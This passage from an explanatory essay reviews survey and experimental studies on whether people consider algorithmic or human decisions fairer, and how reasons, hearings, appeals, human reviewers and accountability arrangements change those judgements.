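In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch tested how readily people switch between a human decider and an algorithm. If people wanted a human because anything else would offend their dignity, they should be reluctant to switch to an algorithm even when it offers other advantages. The study surveyed more than 4,000 people in the United States and gave each of them one of four decisions: who wins a coffee shop's gift card, who gets a bank loan, who enters a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or who has to pay a traffic fine. The survey software assigned either a human or an algorithm to decide, told respondents how the two compared on factors such as cost, speed and accuracy, and let them stay or switch. The human replaced the algorithm rather than reviewing its decision, so the results concern the appeal of a human decider in general.

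When the two differed in no other way and respondents had no information about error rates, 65 per cent chose the human. Bambauer and Risch report similar shares when respondents knew that both made few errors (60 per cent) or that both made many (64 per cent). So a belief that humans make fewer mistakes can explain only a little of the preference, provided that people accepted the survey's figures. As in the hiring experiment, a higher error rate on its own made little difference to the human's appeal.

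The preference gave way quickly when the algorithm had something to offer. The law professors summarise the figures in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*:

- *Price.* When the algorithm cost less or paid more, 61 per cent chose it, against 43 per cent when it offered the same terms as the human. Only 26 per cent chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy at the same price, but 42 per cent did when the algorithm was cheaper.
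- *Accuracy.* When one option made many errors and the other few, 74 per cent picked the more accurate one.
- *Speed.* A faster algorithm attracted 57 per cent, and one that was only as fast as the human attracted 48 per cent.
- *Default.* People tended to stay with whichever decider they started with, 62 per cent with the algorithm and 58 per cent with the human. When the human they started with made many errors and the algorithm few, 72 per cent switched.

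Across all conditions, 52.2 per cent chose the algorithm. The stakes also mattered, but less consistently than the professors' summary suggests. For the traffic fine, 56 per cent wanted a human. But 56.4 per cent wanted the algorithm for the gift card, and 58.4 per cent wanted it for the bank loan, which is surely more serious. People may have been responding to whether the decision involved a benefit or a punishment as much as to the amount at stake. The German survey gives some support to this, since respondents asked for a conversation more often when a decision was punitive.

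Bambauer and Risch conclude that people initially have a mild preference for a human, which practical advantages easily outweigh. For everyday decisions, this is strong evidence against the claim that people generally want a human for the sake of dignity, whatever the practical disadvantages. If a bank charged more for human decisions, many of its customers would probably choose automated ones.

People regularly give up things they value for money, so a customer who accepts the algorithm for a cheaper loan may still care about dignity and feel that the bank has treated her as a number. In the hiring experiment, involving a human affected people's choices about as much as sparing one in five qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. That is a large effect, given that the value people placed on human involvement did not grow with the number of errors.

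Averages can also hide people who won't trade. When the algorithm was cheaper or paid more, 39 per cent still chose the human. Some of them may have wanted a human on principle, but others probably just stayed with the option the survey had given them. Wang and colleagues point out that conjoint weights combine how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it. If six claimants in ten slightly favour the program and the other four refuse to deal with it, the average can favour the official even though most claimants prefer the program. Eight choices per person are too few to identify people like those four with any confidence.

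Bambauer and Risch also deliberately left out the most serious decisions, such as criminal sentencing, where they think people may hold deeper commitments and refuse to give up accuracy to save money. Someone who would let software decide a parking offence to save twenty dollars may well refuse to let it decide a prison sentence.

### Choices that cost nothing

None of the people who chose between hiring systems got or lost a job as a result. Wang and colleagues point out that their respondents could not reject both systems, and that the appeal and the other safeguards appeared to have no drawbacks. A real appeal takes time and effort and may fail, so a tired applicant with other applications to write might not bother. The loan study did include the speed of review in the choice.

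The descriptions were also very short. The hiring experiment described the appeal in one line, which mentioned that human re-review was available but not who would do it, what they could change or how often they changed anything. Respondents had to imagine the reviewer. Those who pictured a patient expert were judging a different kind of review from those who pictured somebody clicking "confirm", and the average weight combines their answers.

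Job seekers can also apply elsewhere, which Marta cannot do with her claim for housing benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether the same pattern holds for people who cannot go elsewhere. Such people might give more weight to an appeal because it is their only recourse, or become more sensitive to mistakes because they cannot escape them.

People may choose a process that they do not consider fair or legitimate. Wang and colleagues asked respondents separately whether AI hiring was legitimate and whether they would apply to employers who use it. On five-point scales, willingness to apply averaged 3.24 and legitimacy 2.85, and about 8 per cent of respondents doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but intended to apply anyway. A claimant might also choose a human reviewer who is easy to persuade and still think that a stricter one would be fairer to everybody else.

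## Which beliefs account for higher fairness ratings

People's choices don't always reflect what they think is fair, so researchers also ask about fairness directly. Each participant reads about one procedure, rates how fair it is, and answers questions about the decision-maker, such as how accurate or well-meaning it seems. If adding a reviewer raises both the fairness rating and the expected accuracy, researchers can use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the rise in fairness is associated with the rise in accuracy, though the results can look more conclusive than they are.

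### How mediation analysis works

Suppose a benefit office tells half of a group of claimants that software decides alone and the other half that an official checks every decision. All of them rate, from 1 to 7, how accurate they expect the decisions to be and how fair the procedure is. A mediation analysis multiplies two numbers: the difference in average expected accuracy between the two groups, and the difference in fairness rating that goes with one extra point of expected accuracy among claimants told the same thing.

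- *The effect of the reviewer on the belief.* Claimants who read about the official expect, say, 0.5 points more accuracy.
- *The association between the belief and fairness.* Among claimants who read the same description, those who expect one point more accuracy rate the procedure 0.6 points fairer.

The product, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, is the *indirect effect*, the part of the fairness gain that comes from higher expected accuracy. If the official raised fairness ratings by 0.5 points in total, the other 0.2 points are the *direct effect*. The name is misleading because those 0.2 points may also come from beliefs the office did not ask about, such as beliefs about respect or accountability.

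The office randomly chose which claimants read about the official, so apart from chance, reading about the official must have caused the difference in expected accuracy. But claimants formed their own expectations of accuracy, and at least three things could link those expectations to fairness ratings even if expecting accuracy does not make the procedure seem fairer. People who generally trust the authorities will rate both accuracy and fairness highly. People who find the procedure fair because it is courteous may assume that a courteous office is also careful, in which case their sense of fairness produces the accuracy rating. And the official may make claimants feel respected while also raising their expectations of accuracy, so an effect of respect on fairness ratings would look like an effect of accuracy.

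All of these would inflate the second number. If a point of accuracy really adds only 0.2 points of fairness, and general trust accounts for the rest of the association, the indirect effect is 0.1 rather than 0.3. The second number can also be too low, because a single question measures a belief imperfectly, which makes its association with fairness look weaker.

The first number, the reviewer's effect on a belief, doesn't have these problems, so a mediation analysis is most convincing when it rules out a belief as an explanation. If adding a reviewer hardly changes a belief, that belief can't explain much of the reviewer's effect on fairness ratings, however closely it is tied to them.

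### What expected accuracy explains

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each participant read about one way of making decisions, applied to three problems: whether the police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, whether a school should admit an applicant, and where the authorities should settle a refugee who needs to find work. Participants never learned how any case turned out. After each scenario, they rated how fair the procedure was and then how accurate they expected it to be, both from 1 to 7.

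| Who decides | Fairness, all scenarios | Expected accuracy | Fairness: police | Fairness: school | Fairness: refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Human with algorithm, always doing her own analysis | 5.20 | 5.2 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Human with algorithm, sometimes doing her own analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

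All the average fairness ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so even the algorithm alone did not strike most people as especially unfair. Adding an official who always did her own analysis raised the algorithm's rating by 0.56 points. Adding one who sometimes did so raised it by 0.20, to about the same rating as a human working without an algorithm.

We can use the study's regression to estimate how much of the difference in fairness ratings could be explained by expected accuracy. With the procedure, the scenario and the participants' backgrounds held constant, each extra point of expected accuracy went with 0.601 more points of fairness. Multiplying the difference in expected accuracy by 0.601 gives an indirect effect for each comparison, which is only approximate because the calculation below uses the raw averages.

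| Comparison | Difference in fairness | Difference in expected accuracy | Part that runs through accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always own analysis, against human alone | +0.31 | +0.30 | +0.18 | 58% |
| Algorithm alone, against human alone | −0.25 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 17% |
| Always own analysis, against algorithm alone | +0.56 | +0.37 | +0.22 | 40% |
| Sometimes own analysis, against algorithm alone | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.11 | 54% |

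Hermstrüwer and Langenbach made the first two comparisons themselves, and their regressions give nearly the same shares. Taking accuracy into account cut the advantage of the official who always does her own analysis over a human alone by 58 per cent, from 0.254 points to 0.107. It cut the penalty for the algorithm alone by only 16 per cent, from 0.249 points to 0.210. Their mediation analysis found a considerable indirect effect through accuracy in the first comparison and no significant one in the second.

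The result for the algorithm alone is the more secure of the two. Participants expected a human and an algorithm to be about equally accurate, and the small difference between 4.90 and 4.83 could easily be chance. Even if each point of expected accuracy raised the fairness rating by a full point, accuracy would explain only 0.07 of the 0.25-point difference in fairness. People who dislike fully automated decisions must therefore, on average, have some reason other than expecting more mistakes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that an earlier study of bail decisions by A. J. Wang (2018) also suggested this.

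Accuracy is a less certain explanation for the appeal of combining the two. Participants rated accuracy immediately after fairness, so some may have chosen an accuracy rating to match the fairness rating they had just given. The two ratings were also strongly correlated. Differences in procedure, scenario and personal background accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings, and adding expected accuracy raised this to 52 per cent. This could mean that people care a great deal about accuracy, or that both ratings reflect the same general approval.

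### What "accurate" may have meant

The third comparison in the second table matters most for an organisation deciding what to provide, because it shows how much adding an attentive reviewer to an algorithm increases legitimacy. About two-fifths of that increase is associated with expected accuracy. This is the best evidence so far that error correction contributes to the increase, but the two-fifths probably reflects other factors too.

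Participants rated how accurately the police would assess the risk of violent crime. Someone could expect an official and an algorithm to do better together without imagining that she catches the algorithm's mistakes. Two separate estimates are often better than one, just as a second doctor's opinion can be useful even if the first doctor made no identifiable error. Participants who expected the official to notice something the algorithm could not consider would also have given a higher accuracy rating, although they were counting on individual judgement. In Marta's case, finding the other Marta Keller's payroll record and taking account of the back pay would both make the decision more accurate in the ordinary sense.

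The remaining three-fifths of the gain need another explanation. Some of the details in the scenarios help to narrow it down.

In the school and refugee scenarios, a person interviewed the applicant or refugee in every version, even when the algorithm then decided alone. People still rated the algorithm alone as least fair in both scenarios, so they weren't simply reacting to the lack of a conversation. But the interviewer in that version couldn't change the result, so the interview would have mattered much only to people who value being heard as a sign of respect.

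The description of the algorithm deciding alone also said that the official had no discretion and could not override its decision. No other description was as final. Some participants may have objected mainly because a wrong decision couldn't be reversed, and might have accepted an algorithm that decided alone if someone could reconsider the case later. The experiment didn't test that version, so it can't separate a dislike of machines from a dislike of decisions that nobody can change.

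Comparing the two officials who worked with an algorithm avoids this problem, because both held the same position, had discretion and the final say, and could be blamed for the decision. The one who always did her own analysis still scored 0.36 points higher, and the difference remained clear after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for expected accuracy. Formal power to override the algorithm and having someone to blame can't explain this difference. Participants seem to have given the official credit for doing the analysis herself. They may have thought that she would notice what was particular about a case, or that people deserve to have someone make the effort, which fits Lind and Tyler's view that people take a careless procedure as a sign that they don't matter much.

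Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want the procedure if it affected them personally, and whether they would want it for the general public. Preferences did not seem to differ between the two. This is weak evidence against the idea that people want a human reviewer mainly because they hope to persuade the reviewer, since they would then have less reason to want one for everybody else. The evidence is weak because "the general public" includes the participant and is a much friendlier description than "a rival for the same school place".

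Scurich and Krauss (2020), whom Hermstrüwer and Langenbach discuss, suggest that people may also object to an algorithm they think does its task correctly, because it makes it easier to discriminate against minorities and the poor. The experiment had no question about this concern. In the RAND survey, Americans did not consistently see algorithms as more biased than humans, but that survey described different decisions.

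### When the person is a police officer

The police scenario doesn't fit a general preference for humans. A police officer deciding alone and an algorithm deciding alone scored practically the same (4.51 and 4.50), while an officer who used the algorithm and always did his own analysis scored 5.02. If participants valued a human decision in itself, they should have rated the officer alone above the algorithm. They preferred the combination to either alone, which may equally mean that they wanted the officer to check the algorithm or the algorithm to check the officer.

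Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. They also describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers. For people who fear the official's prejudice, a reviewer's discretion is a risk, and they may expect little individual judgement or mercy from her.

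But the scenario also differs from the others because it involves a search of everyone in an area, so there is no individual application to consider. People who usually want a reviewer to take account of personal circumstances would have had little reason to want one here. The lower rating may come from distrust of the police, the absence of an individual case, or both.

In the school scenario, people rated the board alone 0.45 points fairer than the algorithm alone. They rated the board with an algorithm slightly higher than the board alone (5.29 and 5.15), but that difference could be chance. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, however, Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. What people expect a reviewer to add depends partly on what they already think of the people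 who would do the reviewing.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The experiment that followed the holiday-rental interviews measured several beliefs other than expected accuracy. It used Mayer and colleagues' model from organisational psychology, which divides trustworthiness into three parts.

- *Ability* means the skills and competence that someone needs for the task.
- *Benevolence* means goodwill towards the person who has to trust them.
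- *Integrity* means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

Yurrita and colleagues had 223 people from countries in the Global North read about a city that had introduced an AI system to find illegal holiday lets. In one version, the system evaluated a reported property and the city sent the owner a warning based on the system's output. In the other, a civil servant looked at the output and used her own judgement to decide whether to send the warning. The story was in the third person so that participants would not rate the procedure by whether it had treated them well.

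Participants answered six questions about ability, five about benevolence and six about integrity, on scales that the researchers converted to run from −3 to +3. They then rated fairness with a single question. This order, the reverse of the one Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used, has its own drawback. People who have just answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's character, and explained their answers in writing, will probably have that character in mind when they rate fairness.

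| Belief | Effect of adding the civil servant (eta squared) | Change in fairness per extra point of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.32 | +0.42 |
| Benevolence | 0.18 | No significant change |
| Integrity | 0.24 | +0.63 |

Eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the difference between the two versions, so whether a civil servant took part accounted for about a third of the variation in perceived ability. These are large effects. The integrity analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not registered the hypothesis in advance.

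The last column compares people who differed in one belief but had the same levels of the other two. People who rated the decision-maker one point higher on ability rated the procedure 0.42 points fairer, and those who rated the decision-maker one point higher on integrity rated it 0.63 points fairer. With ability and integrity held constant, benevolence made no significant difference. Together, the three beliefs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings.

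People may still care whether a reviewer is kind. Those who think an official means well probably also tend to think that she has principles, and when two beliefs overlap, a regression may attribute to one an effect that belongs to both. The researchers also did not report a mediation analysis for benevolence on its own, though they did for the other two beliefs.

Participants didn't think the civil servant was especially kind. The average benevolence rating was −1.68 for the system alone and −0.49 with the civil servant, so adding her improved the rating considerably but left it negative. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this is because citizens can't take their business to another public administration, and because a warning letter may have seemed too harsh even when a person had decided to send it. The second reason is close to a complaint about a lack of mercy. Participants read about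 an official who could have let an owner off but sent the warning anyway, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would have rated a lenient one.

### Two explanations for the same gain

Adding the civil servant raised fairness ratings by 1.25 points. Yurrita and colleagues estimated how much of this increase perceived ability accounted for and, in a separate analysis, how much perceived integrity accounted for. The indirect effect was 1.40 points for ability (95 per cent confidence interval 1.07 to 1.77) and 1.23 points for integrity (0.94 to 1.51). They describe both as complete mediation, meaning that either belief can account for the whole effect.

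The two estimates add up to 2.63 points, more than twice the gain they are supposed to explain, because each analysis left out the other belief. Participants who thought the civil servant was able also tended to think she had integrity, so each estimate reflects the effects of both beliefs. The estimates therefore can't show how much of the gain, if any, each belief produced.

In the same data, participants who agreed with the city's rules on holiday lets saw more integrity in the decision-maker and rated the procedure as fairer. Their agreement has nothing to do with who reviews the cases, but as a common cause of both ratings it strengthens the association between integrity and fairness that the mediation analysis relies on. The effect was weak, but there may be other common causes that nobody measured, such as general trust in local government. Yurrita and colleagues also cite research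 by Colquitt and Rodell (2011) on managers and their staff, in which fairness and some parts of trustworthiness influenced each other, so the effect probably runs in both directions here too.

Integrity is also close in meaning to fairness. People who say that an office keeps to acceptable principles have nearly said that it is fair, so it isn't surprising that one answer predicts the other. Ability is less similar in meaning to fairness, so its association with fairness ratings is more informative, even though the coefficient is smaller.

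The three scales fit the five beliefs about reviewers only loosely.

| Belief about the reviewer | Nearest scale | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Ability | Partly: the questions also cover the capacity to process data |
| Individual judgement | Ability, with some benevolence | Partly: ability includes adapting to changing conditions |
| Mercy | Benevolence | Poorly: goodwill does not have to mean leniency |
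| Accountability | Integrity | Poorly: an official can have principles and answer to nobody |
| Respect | Benevolence | Partly: goodwill and courtesy often go together |

The ability scale is the most useful of the three here, but it mixes error correction with individual judgement. Its questions come from earlier work on automated management, which had adapted them to cover both data processing and flexibility. This mix may explain why the civil servant made such a large difference to perceived ability, even though the American participants expected a human and an algorithm to be about equally accurate. Someone who thinks that software rarely makes mistakes but can't cope with unusual cases would rate it high on accuracy and low on adaptability.

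The experiment also shows why it is risky to infer causes from what people say in interviews. The landlords had judged integrity mostly by the grounds for a decision, so the experiment varied whether the system checked cases against rules or estimated a probability. This change alone had no measurable effect on perceived integrity. Adding a civil servant had a large effect, although the landlords had mentioned officials mainly in connection with ability and benevolence.

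### When errors are likely

Another way to test the error-correction explanation is to see whether people still value a person's involvement when mistakes are likely. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman (2022) found that human governance, a person's involvement in controlling the algorithm, raised perceived legitimacy even when the decisions were likely to result in significant errors.

Error correction could still explain the gain, depending on which errors participants had in mind. As with the error rates in the hiring experiment, they may have been thinking either of errors that remained in the final decisions or of errors in the algorithm's output. In the first case, they approved of a person who didn't seem to be preventing the errors, which counts against error correction. In the second, the person would have more to correct.

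It would be more informative to know whether the gain in fairness ratings grows as errors become more common. In the hiring experiment, the value of having a human decide did not grow as errors became more common.

A human reviewer may also affect perceived legitimacy differently from perceived fairness. Someone who thinks an official has the right to decide could find the official's involvement legitimate without expecting it to improve decisions. That belief is about accountability or authority, and neither expected accuracy nor the three trustworthiness scales would measure it well.

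### Why some experiments find little or no gain

Not every experiment finds that adding a reviewer makes an algorithm seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues discuss an experiment by Ruotong Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) in which participants rated an algorithm as no fairer when a person supervised every decision it made. An earlier loan experiment by Yurrita's group also found no significant difference when a person looked only at cases in which the system had low confidence.

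Yurrita and colleagues offer two explanations for the different result in their later experiment. Both experiments that found no gain used supervisory control, whereas theirs used advisory control. Yurrita and colleagues also asked about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before asking about fairness. Because they changed the role and the questions together, their experiment can't show which change mattered.

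The American results give some support to the first explanation. The official who only sometimes did her own analysis formally decided every case, but in practice her role was close to supervision. She added 0.20 points to the algorithm's rating, barely a third of what the more thorough official added. So the formal division between advisory and supervisory control may matter less than how much work participants think the person does, and they may assume that someone who "supervises" an algorithm does very little.

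A gain as small as 0.20 points is also easy to miss. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach calculated that an experiment with 400 people in each group could reliably detect a difference of about 0.27 points or more, even with a lenient test, if its ratings varied about as much as theirs did. They detected the 0.20-point gain partly because they collected three ratings from each participant. An experiment of similar size with one rating per person could therefore easily find no significant gain from a supervisor when there was a small one.

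The order of the questions may also account for some of the difference. The civil servant added 1.25 points in the holiday-rental experiment, more than twice the 0.56 points that the most thorough official added in the American one. Asking people whether a decision-maker has goodwill and principles probably makes an algorithm look worse than if they had thought only about the quality of its decisions. But the scenarios and participants also differed, and sending a warning letter to a suspected rule-breaker may call for a human more than assigning a school place does.

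The complexity of the task also matters. Nagtegaal (2021) studied how public employees judge decisions that managers make about them. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's summary, the employees thought a human was fairer than an algorithm for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and an algorithm was fairer for simple ones. They rated a human working with an algorithm in between, but not significantly differently from a human alone. A wish for individual judgement would explain this pattern, since a simple calculation leaves a human nothing to weigh. But employees may also expect an algorithm to make fewer mistakes on simple tasks, so the pattern does not show which belief accounts for the ratings.

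Yurrita and colleagues point to another of Nagtegaal's results. For complex tasks, people preferred a human with an algorithm to a human alone when they could compare the two, but not when each person saw only one. People may not think about what an algorithm or a human adds until they see a procedure without it. A reviewer's presence could therefore affect side-by-side choices, like those in the hiring experiment, more than separate ratings. A new claimant who receives a single letter from the benefit office is much like the people who saw only one procedure, while Marta can compare it with the time when an official opened the file.

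## Whether reasons, hearings and appeals can replace the reviewer

Researchers can give an automated process one feature that people may expect from a human, such as reasons or a hearing, without adding a person. If people then think the process is as fair as a human decision, that feature was probably part of what they valued in the human.

### What a substitution test can show

Suppose Marta's benefit office sends refusals with or without reasons, and claimants rate each letter's fairness from 1 to 7. Without reasons, they give an official's letter 4.5 and a program's letter 4.0. Adding reasons raises the program's letter to 4.5, the same as the official's letter without reasons. The office can't yet conclude that reasons replace the official, because it doesn't know how claimants would rate an official's letter with reasons.

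| Invented ratings | No reasons | With reasons, if they replace something the official offered | With reasons, if people simply like reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's letter | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Program's letter | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the official's letter still scores 4.5 when reasons are added, claimants had probably assumed that an official has reasons whether or not she writes them down, so stating them helps only the program. If her letter rises to 5.0, people value reasons equally from an official and a program. The office could still use reasons to make up for the missing official, but it would not have learned why people preferred her.

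The test can mislead in other ways. If the official's letter already scores near the top of the scale, its score has little room to rise, and the gap may shrink for that reason alone. One substitute can also provide several things at once. A letter that discusses Marta's back pay gives her information, suggests that the office looked at her circumstances, and may seem courteous. A substitute may also fail even though people want what it was meant to provide, for example if they want a hearing but don't believe that a program can listen.

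### Letters that give reasons

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested the effect of giving reasons for both human and automated decisions. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education, and showed each person three official letters. The letters concerned an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a business psychology graduate's application for a master's degree in psychology.

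About half the participants read letters signed by an official. The signature was the only indication that a human had made the decision. The other participants read unsigned letters that began by stating that the decision was fully automated.

The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of reason:

- *No reasons.* The letter gave only the outcome.
- *Empty reasons.* It added that the decision followed the applicable regulations.
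- *A general rule.* It listed the criteria, such as the capacity of the daycare centres the mother had chosen.
- *Counterfactual reasons.* It gave the criteria and explained what would have led to a different outcome. The mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.
- *Causal reasons.* It gave the criteria and explained what had led to this outcome. None of the centres she had named had a free place.

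Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the applicant was treated, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table gives estimates from their regressions, which control for the scenario and participants' backgrounds.

| Kind of reason | Rise in fairness, official's letter | Rise in fairness, automated letter | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
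| Empty | +0.39 | +0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 | 0.21 |
| Causal | +0.82 | +1.22 | 0.19 |

Reasons about the applicant's own case also made the official's letters seem much fairer, so much of their benefit isn't specific to automation. But they raised the fairness ratings of the automated letters by nearly 0.4 points more, which cut the gap between the automated and official's letters by about two-thirds. The scale's upper limit of 7 doesn't explain the larger gain, because few ratings were close to it.

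The results differed between scenarios.

| Gap between official's and automated letters | No reasons | Counterfactual reasons | Causal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| University admission | More than 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Refugee transfer | More than 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Daycare place | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

With either kind of individual reason, the gap remained statistically significant only for the daycare place. Henning and Langenbach therefore describe the gap as effectively closed in the other two scenarios. That is convincing for university admission but less so for the refugee transfer, where a rough calculation from the reported p-value suggests that the true gap with causal reasons could be anything from zero to about 0.4 points.

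### Information, judgement or respect

The reasons that narrowed the gap most were about the applicant's own case. The researchers had expected individual reasons to work because they contain more information, but that can't be the whole explanation. A general rule contains more information than a remark about applicable regulations, yet it made no significant difference overall in the official's letters and scored lower in the university scenario. The university rule was the longest, and the researchers suggest that its length may have put people off.

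A wish for control doesn't explain the results well either. A counterfactual reason tells the mother what she could do differently next time, so it should appeal to someone who wants to influence the outcome. The counterfactual reason did no better than a causal reason overall and worse in the daycare scenario, perhaps because it seemed to blame her for being choosy.

A simpler explanation is that people who see a signature assume somebody looked at the case. If they learn that a program decided, they may not assume the details were considered until the letter shows it. Wanting the details considered is close to wanting individual judgement, but the letters offered much less than that. The causal letter to the mother compares her list of centres with the free places, without considering anything the rule leaves out or making an exception for her. A letter from a similar program could identify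 exactly which payment put Marta over the limit without taking into account that it was back pay. The study used decisions with clear criteria, so it doesn't show how well reasons would work where officials have discretion, which is where individual judgement matters most.

Respect could also explain this, since a specific explanation treats the applicant as someone the office owes an answer. The question about treatment does little to test this, because people's answers to it closely tracked their ratings of the decision (a correlation of 0.88). Even the empty remark about regulations raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which looks more like a response to courtesy or reassurance than to information. But the remark did not narrow the gap, so basic courtesy is probably not what people miss in an automated letter.

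### A hearing before a machine

Applicants usually get reasons after the decision, when it is too late to add anything. A hearing lets them speak beforehand, and a program can hold one. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 people in the United States to read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. His request was denied in every version. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

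In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Participants then rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

| Change in the procedure | Average change in fairness |
|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 |
| People can follow how the decision came about | +0.31 |

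If these effects are additive, an algorithm that offers both a hearing and an understandable decision scores about 0.14 points higher than a human who offers neither, but 0.47 points lower than a human who offers both. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". A hearing raised ratings for both human and algorithmic decisions, so the result is better evidence of what can compensate for a missing human than of why people wanted one.

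Still, participants saw some meaning in a hearing before a machine. They could expect the algorithm to take account of what John said, which is enough for someone who values a hearing as a means of control. It is harder to tell whether speaking to a computer also gave him a sense of standing. Someone who believes that being heard by a person honours human dignity can object that its value doesn't depend on fairness ratings, and that no test of substitutes could therefore settle whether it can be replaced. The Nation (2026) makes a related objection, that robot judges can at best make people feel they have received justice, because they compute rather than deliberate.

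An exploratory mediation analysis linked the human's advantage more closely to expected accuracy and thoroughness than to understanding John's position or giving him a voice. This seems to conflict with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that expected accuracy explained little of the penalty for an algorithm that decides alone. Some of the difference may come from the thoroughness question, which was about whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts. That is close to individual judgement, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked nothing like it. But this analysis has the same weakness as other mediation analyses.

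The sentencing scenario is weak evidence that people don't value human judges largely for their mercy. John had not meant to kill anyone and asked for a lighter sentence, but received the maximum. If they did value judges largely for mercy, replacing the judge with an algorithm should have lowered fairness ratings much more here than in the dispute over a camera. The estimated difference was only 0.20 points, which could easily be due to chance.

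### The chance to appeal

An appeal gives people a chance to be heard and the possibility of a new decision, and it doesn't have to involve a human reviewer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues varied appeals, explanations and human oversight independently in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). Their 267 participants read that a bank's system had rejected Kim's online application for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday.

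With an explanation, Kim learned how much each piece of information had counted and what would have led to approval. With oversight, a bank employee checked a decision only if the algorithm had low confidence in it. In one kind of appeal, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would decide again. In the other, a human reviewer would make a completely new decision from the information Kim had already given.

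| What the bank offered | Rating | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Fairness of the information | 0.22 |
| Human oversight | Fairness of the procedure | Below 0.01 (no significant effect) |
| Appeal | Fairness of the procedure | 0.14 |

The appeal clearly improved ratings of the procedure. Oversight by an employee did not, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that it has no effect. People who rated the procedure one point higher also rated overall fairness 0.87 points higher, compared with 0.27 points for people who rated the information one point higher. Appeals may therefore matter more to overall fairness than explanations do, although the researchers did not test this directly.

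Participants rated the two kinds of appeal about equally, even though only one guaranteed a human decision. The appeal to a human reviewer scored higher on only one of the seven questions about the procedure, whether it met ethical and moral standards. So the chance to appeal seems to have mattered more than who would hear it, at least when each participant saw only one arrangement.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with what people value in a reviewer. One question about the procedure was whether Kim could have the outcome corrected, and the appeal affected answers to that question far more than any others. Participants in the version without an appeal also read that the bank didn't allow one because of time constraints, and this excuse may have annoyed them.

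Even with an appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a human would decide again. With either appeal, participants rated Kim's influence over the outcome even lower than Kim's voice. In their written answers, 75 participants wanted more human involvement, whether or not the employee was there, and 47 wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with a person. No version had a human making the original decision, so the experiment can't show whether an automated decision with an appeal would be rated as highly as a human one.

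A human with only a slightly larger role can apparently close the fairness gap. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision, the gap disappeared even if the human checked very little. It closed completely among White and conservative participants, though not in every group.

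Kim's bank employee handled only uncertain cases and might never have seen the application, whereas the judge had the final say in every case. People may therefore care a lot about whether a person has authority over their case, even if that person hardly examines it. Reasons and appeals do not replace that authority. But people want more than authority, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated the official who always did her own analysis higher.

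### Who has to answer, and to whom

*When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Big Data & Society*) reports an experiment in which 978 people in China imagined that they were about to receive a welfare subsidy. In the scenario, an AI system calculated the amount, and staff at the social security office confirmed it. The experiment varied whether the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it had to explain the decision, and whether a group of political leaders, experts or citizens could demand the explanation. Each participant rated fairness, acceptance and trust for three of the nine combinations.

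| Comparison | Difference in trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| People answer, rather than the AI system | +0.10 |
| Officials answer, rather than developers | +0.30 |
| Citizens ask, rather than political leaders | +0.12 |
| Experts ask, rather than citizens | −0.18 |

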